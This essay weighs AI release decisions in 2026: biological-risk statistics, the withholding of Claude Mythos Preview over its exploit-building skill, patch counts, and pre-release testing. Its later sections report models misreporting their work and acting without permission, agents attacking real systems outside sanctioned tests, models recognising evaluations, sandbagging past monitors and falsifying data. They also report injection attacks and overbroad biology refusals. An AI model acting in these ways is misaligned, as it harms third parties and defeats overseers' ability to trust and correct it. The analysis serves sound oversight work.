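Comparing a new model with those already available is a sensible way to decide whether releasing it increases the risk. Meta made this comparison in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and concluded that its model added no serious risks beyond those already present. But the total risk can still grow over many releases that each pass this test. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model's level, no single increase would look alarming or be detectable in a small trial, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6.

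No one has publicly linked an open-weight model to a biological attack. A successful large attack would be hard to miss, so this is evidence against predictions that free access to the models of 2024 and 2025 would quickly lead to disaster. It is much weaker evidence about attempts, because people who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. It also provides little evidence about models as capable as Mythos 5.2, because nobody has released the weights of one.

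A safeguard on a closed model matters only to the extent that the model is more useful to an attacker than anything available without safeguards. If Claude refuses an attacker who then gets equally good help from a downloaded model, the refusal has delayed the attacker by only a few hours. In 2025 the gap was probably small for most beginners, since even the best models had helped them little in the laboratory. It may be larger now, but it will shrink as open-weight models improve. The safeguards therefore give people time to prepare, as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did. Other defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, have to be ready when that time runs out.

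### Three quiet years

Biological attacks, unlike mass-produced fake news, are so rare that a year without one is nearly certain whether or not AI has made them more likely.

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack was 1% a year before AI, and AI has raised it to 3%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, although researchers have asked experts to forecast the risk with and without safeguards. The table shows how often each rate would produce a record with no attacks.

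| Length of the record | Chance of no attack at 1% a year | Chance of no attack at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 97% | 91% |
| 10 years | 90% | 74% |
| 30 years | 74% | 40% |

Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after three quiet years, still give the higher one a 48% probability. They would need about 144 quiet years to become 95% confident in the lower rate. A single attack would change their view much more, raising their belief in the higher rate from 50% to 75%, because an attack in any given year is three times as likely at that rate. But the safeguards are meant to prevent such an attack, and the record is still short because ASL-3 began only in May 2025.

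Suppose, using the same figures, that the safeguards work perfectly and keep the rate at 1% when it would otherwise have been 3%. The chance they have prevented at least one attack over three years is then only about 6%. So even on assumptions that favour the developers, the safeguards have most likely prevented no attacks yet. Like the restriction in the fraud example, they may still be worth having.

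### What the safeguards cost biologists

Critics of the warnings have a good case about the 2025 models. The developers acted before they had established the danger, and the best laboratory evidence, which came later, suggests that those models gave beginners little help. But the ASL-3 classifiers covered a narrow range of requests, and Anthropic had said openly that they might prove unnecessary. They were a precaution with little downside, and they gave the company practice before its models improved.

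The safeguards on Fable 5 were far more burdensome. Its launch drew a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it passed questions about biology, chemistry and other subjects to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi, who shares Anthropic's concern about misuse, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Restrictions on other Claude models had already hindered public health research. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) reports that biosafety restrictions limited which Claude models a team could use to test how well AI retrieves virus data, which scientists need to track outbreaks.

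Anthropic answered that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. When a question triggered the classifiers, a less capable model answered it instead. In August 2026 new classifiers cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly for questions about health and education. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design remained off limits. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from the same month, confirmed that all biologists and chemists except the first few participants in a special access programme would have to use its Opus models instead of Fable 5.

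Whether the safeguards do more good than harm depends on figures that nobody has. If they cut the yearly chance of an attack by two percentage points, and an attack would cost £20 billion, they are worth up to £400 million a year. If they cut it by only 0.02 points, because attackers can use other models or because something else is the main obstacle to an attack, they are worth £4 million. The safeguards also delay some treatments and vaccines, because researchers have to use a weaker model. These delays are as hard to observe as a prevented attack, and a developer that worries only about attacks will tend to leave them out of its calculation.

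Giving verified scientists fuller access reduces that burden without opening the model to everyone. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals looser biology safeguards on models including Mythos. Verification would do little to stop a trained insider, such as a scientist at a respected laboratory, from misusing that access.

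## Was it right to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in 2026?

Warnings about hacking should be easier to check than warnings about biological weapons, because cyberattacks happen every day and people repair thousands of software flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws. Of all such cases, people most often compare this one with GPT-2.

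Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic released a version to the public nine weeks later, on 9 June, as Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so the abilities that had worried Anthropic stayed with the approved users of Claude Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off both models because the American government had barred it from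 giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

### What exactly was the warning?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

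Finding a flaw in software and building something that takes advantage of it, called an exploit, are separate skills. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned about the ability to build exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment using flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. The paper adds that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

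The harm forecasts were much vaguer. Anthropic wrote that such abilities "could" make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive, and that other models would soon have them. Carlini and colleagues expected a difficult transition, after which defenders would gain more from AI than attackers would. None of these forecasts included a probability, a date or an estimate of how many more attacks to expect.

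Anthropic was clearer about the purpose of the delay. It wanted to give defenders a head start on securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available, and to give itself time to develop safeguards for a public release.

Others besides Anthropic made the forecast. In interviews published eleven days before the announcement, three prominent security specialists said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). People who work in security may also gain from such fears, but they had no stake in making this model sound formidable.

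### Was the model as capable as Anthropic said?

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. It asked models to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step job that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the job in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the job in six of ten attempts and also solved a second network that every earlier model had failed to solve, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

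The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. That is still serious, since many real organisations have weak security.

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combining results from about fifteen tests. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead.

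Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that the models appeared equal partly because some tests used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because others were too easy to separate the two. The lack of a catastrophe gives the sceptics some support, because GPT-5.5 was also well above earlier models. But the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards, so GPT-5.5's launch suggests that Anthropic might have been able to release a model with safeguards sooner. It provides little evidence about releasing Mythos Preview without them.

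Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large software organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, though, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. (Recognising a flaw may be a good deal easier than finding it in a large program.)

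The hardest test of this skill was probably curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area was that it raised fewer false alarms than other models and was better at identifying which flaws mattered, which saves human reviewers time.

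### The tests on government systems

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours (The Next Web, 2026). An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified flaws during a test, some of them within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*).

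The official's account is consistent with AISI's results, but Warner's second-hand account goes well beyond them. Security specialists quoted in IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) noted that the exercise was controlled and that an outsider would have to get onto a classified network before attacking anything there. They also said that Mythos needs an expert to guide it to critical flaws, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which the model worked by itself, or with the experience of Anthropic's untrained engineers. Without published methods or results, the government exercise adds little to what AISI and Epoch AI had already established.

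### What the sceptics got right

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was blunter. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also complained that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to take its data on trust.

Epoch AI's review partly supports Schneier on finding flaws. But the best evidence of a leap concerns exploits, so comparing how well models find flaws doesn't rebut it. Other observers were divided. The developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host accused of alarmism for a video about the model, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

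Schneier's complaint about trust was fair in June, when Anthropic had published few details. But in April Anthropic had given outsiders a way to check some of its claims later, by posting digital fingerprints of several unreleased reports and promising to publish the reports once the disclosure process was over. Nobody can feasibly write a different report with the same fingerprint, so a match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, though not that the flaw it describes was important.

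### Did the delay buy time for repairs?

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The security company VulnCheck reviewed it in September, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had been fixed. A repair rate of 0.8% after five months looks very poor for a programme meant to secure the world's most important software.

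The 0.8% is misleading, though, because the 26,153 findings appear to be what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls "candidates", meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Some of these are bound to be duplicates, harmless bugs or mistakes. Of the findings in the ledger, 7% were fixed. The fixed total is also uncertain, because Anthropic's own summary page gave it as 421 at the time. Some of the difference may be repairs whose details Anthropic had not yet published, but Garrity found other mismatches between Anthropic's lists and suspected that nobody had reviewed them properly.

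VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in showing that raw counts from an AI company need expert interpretation. Anthropic has an interest in large counts. But Garrity worked from Anthropic's published data, so anyone can repeat the count.

The ledger leaves out much of the repair work. It covers open-source projects, while many Glasswing partners were checking their own products. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Public counts also lag because software companies normally wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update first.

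Other problems with the counts make Glasswing look better than it was. Among the flaws that the software's maintainers also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Anthropic's hired reviewers had agreed with Claude far more often in April. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic can't claim credit for those repairs, but they support its argument for urgency, because if other people were finding the same flaws independently, attackers could find them too.

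The share of reported flaws known to be patched later rose, but not by much. By 2 November, Anthropic had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12% of the flaws reported. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%.

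The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average patching rate since May, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The main limit on the head start was therefore the number of people available to check and repair code, and a longer delay would have helped only as fast as those people could work.

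A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and in the meantime it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Users are therefore less safe than counts of patched flaws suggest.

The repairs alone don't justify withholding Mythos Preview, because Anthropic could have paid for the same searches and released the model to everyone on the same day. Withholding it helped only to the extent that defenders fixed flaws that attackers with the model would otherwise have exploited first. Nobody has counted those flaws, but there were probably some. Mozilla's figures show that it fixed 14 months' worth of bugs in a month, which removed many of the targets an attacker would have looked for. The defenders' head start may also have been less exclusive than Anthropic intended. According to the news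 site The Slop, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.

### Have unguarded models caught up?

The lag between open-weight and closed models indicates how long a head start like this can last, since users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but cautioned that the figure did not predict when open-weight models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

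A second test that month supported this caution. UK AISI and CAISI, which test AI models for the British and American governments, examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its developer published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On AISI's simulated company network, it completed 17 steps on average, fewer than the 22 Mythos Preview had managed in April. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

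The next contender was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests work with known software flaws. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%. The difference doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was better, because Epoch AI suspects that the leading models are already close to the highest score possible on CyberGym. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms examined the model, an arrangement similar to Glasswing but much shorter.

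On 16 October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking and put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level depends on the date from which those months are counted. Counting back from October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, when the best models were much weaker.

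Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported a more worrying result in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had warned of this danger in April. So within about seven months of the announcement, an unguarded model could do some of what Anthropic feared, even if it had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview.

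Some writers think this makes the dispute pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap. Tests of Kimi K3 a month later showed this was premature. Uren's argument is also stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay, since Anthropic had said from the start that other models would soon have these abilities.

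### Did attacks change?

If withholding Mythos Preview prevented many attacks, some of them should begin to appear as unguarded models catch up with it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that members of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get round the limits on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. In August researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

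Within six days in November, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Security Agency and several other organisations suffered outages. Many people on social media thought they were a coordinated attack. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, every affected organisation said that hackers were not the cause, and most blamed an upgrade or fix that had gone wrong. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack".

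The outages may instead have been caused by the repairs. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos. It suggests that the rush to patch is breaking things. That is plausible, but not every upgrade is a security patch. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) attributes the aviation authority's trouble to a router upgrade.

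Nanos and colleagues also list thefts and breaches from the same few weeks, including the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's loss of $6.34 billion. A list like this can't show that attacks have become more common, because somebody could have compiled one in any recent year. It also doesn't link the incidents to open-weight models. The 100,000 disclosures don't measure attacks either, since each flaw counts toward the total whether a defender reports and repairs it or a criminal exploits it.

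Better evidence should arrive fairly soon. Suppose a country records 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year and they occur independently. Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 90 from one year to the next, so a rise of 20%, or 200 attacks, would stand out within a year. In the biology example, it took 144 quiet years to become confident that the rate had not tripled. Real attacks come in waves and victims often hide them, so a real count would be messier. But insurers and governments could still compare attacks in the months before and after the release of a capable open-weight model.

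Anthropic's forecast of more frequent and destructive attacks has not yet been confirmed or refuted. By the end of November, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months, and defenders had spent more than seven months fixing flaws.

### How the case compares with GPT-2

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence at the start** | Samples of the model's writing | Working exploits and confirmed flaws, with a government test the same month |
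| **Harm feared** | Spam, fake news, impersonation and abusive posts | Attacks through software flaws that nobody has fixed |
| **Length of the delay** | Nine months until full release | Nine weeks until release with safeguards; hacking abilities still restricted |
| **Similar model available to anyone** | After about four to seven months | After about five months at the earliest |
| **Use of the time** | Credibility surveys and an unreliable detector | Hundreds of known repairs to open-source software, and many more to partners' products |

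The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than it had been for GPT-2. OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fluent text, while Anthropic could show software makers flaws in their own products, many of which the makers agreed were real. The two models also differed greatly in hacking ability. According to The Decoder, researchers found that GPT-2 could handle only hacking tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, while the best models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, could manage tasks that take about three hours.

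The feared harm was also more specific and had a clearer remedy. Programmers can fix a software flaw permanently, whereas nine months was not enough time to stop the public from believing fake news. But neither company said how much harm it expected or by when.

Anthropic's initial decision also looks sound on cost. The company estimated that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion over nine weeks. If releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards had raised that by 0.12%, the extra damage would have matched the $104 million that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. Given AISI's results, an increase of that size was easily possible. The comparison leaves out what ordinary users lost by waiting, which could be much more than $104 million, but they got most of the model's other abilities in June. Anthropic was right not to release the model without safeguards in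 April, even though nobody can point to an attack that the decision prevented.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic needed nine weeks to release a guarded version, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 in April without obvious harm. The case for continuing to restrict the hacking abilities also weakens as open-weight models improve. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project needs those abilities as much as a bank does, and attackers who download a model don't have to apply for access. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, in three tiers. If open-weight models keep closing the gap, the restriction will mostly hold back defenders unless Anthropic keeps widening access.

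## What can testing before release show about dangers that never appeared?

An AI developer can copy a model, give the same tasks to one copy with a safeguard and another without it, and count how often each goes wrong. It can also repeat a test after fixing a fault. Pre-deployment testing can therefore give a direct estimate of how much difference a precaution makes, which a year without incidents can't.

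OpenAI made such a comparison for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, describes simulated workplaces in which vague instructions and complicated permissions made it easy for a model to make mistakes. In some runs the model also received a confirmation policy, with rules on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table shows how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something the user had not wanted, such as leaking data or buying something without permission.

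| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all unwanted outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's overall failure rate by more than half. It made little difference to Astra, probably because OpenAI had already trained that model to be careful. Someone who looked only at Astra's results might call the policy unnecessary and miss how much it helped Sol.

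These figures cover only part of what would have happened without the policy. OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, so Sol would not fail 18.8% of the time in an ordinary office, and a simulated purchase costs nobody any money. Forecasting harm from these results requires estimating how often the tested situation comes up and how much damage would follow.

### Tests that went wrong on the real internet

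In July 2026 two accidents showed what models without their usual safeguards can do outside a simulation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, and concluded that they would have.

Britain's AISI also had an accident at the end of the month. According to OpenAI, AISI had switched off the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its underlying ability, and had given the agents internet access to download tools. In a paper quoted by Willison, AISI reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious instance, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attack. The attempts failed, and AISI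 knows of no resulting harm.

These accidents are the closest anyone has come to seeing how models without the added safeguards behave in real conditions. They are evidence that models can misbehave outside artificial tests. But AISI had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, and it asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. OpenAI's conclusion about Hugging Face rests on its own tests, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in clearing its public products.

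### From a test result to a decision

A company has to take several steps between measuring a danger and deciding what to do about it. Some of these leave a record that outsiders can check years later. GPT-6 Astra's release shows how this works:

1. **Describe the threat.** OpenAI's top level of hacking ability, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI publishes its framework of levels, so outsiders can check that the definition came before the result.
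2. **Measure it.** Testers usually switch safeguards off at this stage. The system card gives many scores, but outsiders can't repeat tests that OpenAI keeps private.
3. **Compare the result with the threshold.** On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. That is a dated public statement from before the launch.
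4. **Reduce the danger.** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Outsiders get only a general description, partly because the details would help attackers.
5. **Test again.** Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. When it had 15 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Outsiders can try similar attacks on the public model.
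6. **Release, restrict or delay.** OpenAI slowed the launch to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. The dates and terms are public, but the discussions behind them are not.

The order matters because a company that publishes its threshold first can't quietly move it after seeing the score. Such promises are often called if-then commitments. Corrections matter too, and OpenAI's card has a dated log recording that the company set up a health test wrongly and later removed a chart comparing models. Some of this record-keeping now relates to new rules in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework explaining how its practices fit them.

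The last step, deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, is the hardest to check. Astra reached the Critical level, but OpenAI still released it because its framework allows a release at that level once stronger safeguards are good enough. Someone has to judge whether an 8.5% success rate for attackers meets that standard, because no test can settle it.

### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

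In 2025 CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also reports that OpenAI worked with the government institutes to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

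The demonstration proves that the flaws were real. How much harm the repair prevented depends on whether a criminal would also have found the flaws and how long they could be exploited. If CAISI found them only after the product's launch in July 2025, users were exposed in the meantime.

Two teams that test a system separately can compare their results to estimate the chance that someone else would have found a flaw. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 10, including 5 that the first team also found. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so an attacker with similar skill and time might have found about a quarter of them. If the second team's 10 flaws are also about a quarter of all the flaws, there would be about 40 in total. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, which would leave about 15 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since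 both teams tend to find the easy ones.

OpenAI made a larger repair after the Hugging Face break-in. It built a test that gave the model extremely hard or impossible hacking problems, with an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it did not design any training specifically to pass this test, which makes the result more convincing.

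AISI then tried a different version of the same situation, a simulated hacking contest in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the contest in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, so the fault that OpenAI had apparently eliminated in its own test was still present in AISI's. Adding an instruction that made the prohibition more explicit reduced this to 2 of 500 runs, but a customer who forgets to include that instruction doesn't get the protection.

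### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model nobody got to use

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain also said it had become less lazy (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). This may be connected to its acting without permission, since a model that gives up less easily has more occasions to go too far.

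A model that the public can't use can't harm its users, so the absence of harm doesn't show whether the model was dangerous, as with the perfect precaution in the fraud example. Any judgement of OpenAI's decision has to rest on the tests.

An outsider would first want to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra failed compared with earlier models on the same tests. OpenAI had run one suitable test on GPT-6 Astra and Sol. In a simulation, it gave both models 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If GPT-6.1 Astra had received 70 flags, it would have been about twice as bad as its predecessor but no worse than Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The cancellation would then reflect a higher standard more than a new danger. If the model had received 700 flags, there would be much more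 reason for alarm.

The outsider would also need to know:

- what standard the model missed, and whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results
- how bad the worst failures were, since deleting a customer's files is much more serious than overstating how thoroughly the model checked its work
- whether safeguards such as the confirmation policy brought the failure rate back down, in which case OpenAI could perhaps have released the model with them.

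Jain's published remarks cover almost none of this. Jain identifies the two problems and says OpenAI sets a very high bar for what it releases, but gives no failure rates and doesn't say where the bar is. OpenAI could publish GPT-6.1 Astra's scores alongside those of its other models without helping attackers.

The timing of the announcement gave sceptics some grounds for doubt, though it is weak evidence about the model either way. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and in the same month that OpenAI's chief executive had joined a call to slow AI development. But OpenAI was also about to hold its annual developer conference, which is an awkward time to cancel a product.

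The decision still looks reasonable based on what is public. GPT-6 Astra remained available, so customers lost only the improvements. An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had reason to cancel it even without believing it would cause a disaster. For the same reason, the cancellation is weak evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was a serious danger to the public. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI also wants its models to be safe inside the company, where withholding a release doesn't protect anyone.

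### Two kinds of testing error

Testers can raise an alarm about a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 20% of the safe ones. Out of 400 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 76 of the 380 safe ones, so about four in five of the flagged models would be safe. A pass would be much more informative, since only 2 of the 306 models that passed would be dangerous.

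Real tests produce false alarms for several reasons. Testers choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and they often switch off safeguards that users would have. VentureBeat reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to find the most concerning things the models might try, and was not estimating how likely the opportunities were to arise. High scores on written biology tests turned out to be a poor guide to how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. Automatic monitors also make mistakes. OpenAI's monitor has a top severity level for actions that seem to be part of a broader harmful plan, and apart from tests of the monitor itself, every alarm at that level has been false.

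A test can miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it, as AISI's contest showed. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

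Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the worry that Astra might be behaving well just to pass. Suppose that half of the 20 dangerous models in the example recognise the test and behave perfectly. The test then catches only 9 of the 20, and 11 of the 315 models that pass are dangerous. Passing now lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 3.5%, instead of to 0.7%.

OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognize by using its employees' real coding tasks. Astra's reasoning still suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown signs of suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so test recognition doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. But this check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write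 down, and OpenAI found that Astra could do much more without written reasoning than earlier models.

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, but the result means that testers might not notice if a model decided to sandbag by itself.

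A safe model can also look dangerous because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI found that Astra often considered whether the hacking contest was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 12% figure would exaggerate the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated and then acted on that belief, so a model's belief that it is being tested is little reassurance.

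### Why quiet releases make testing look unnecessary

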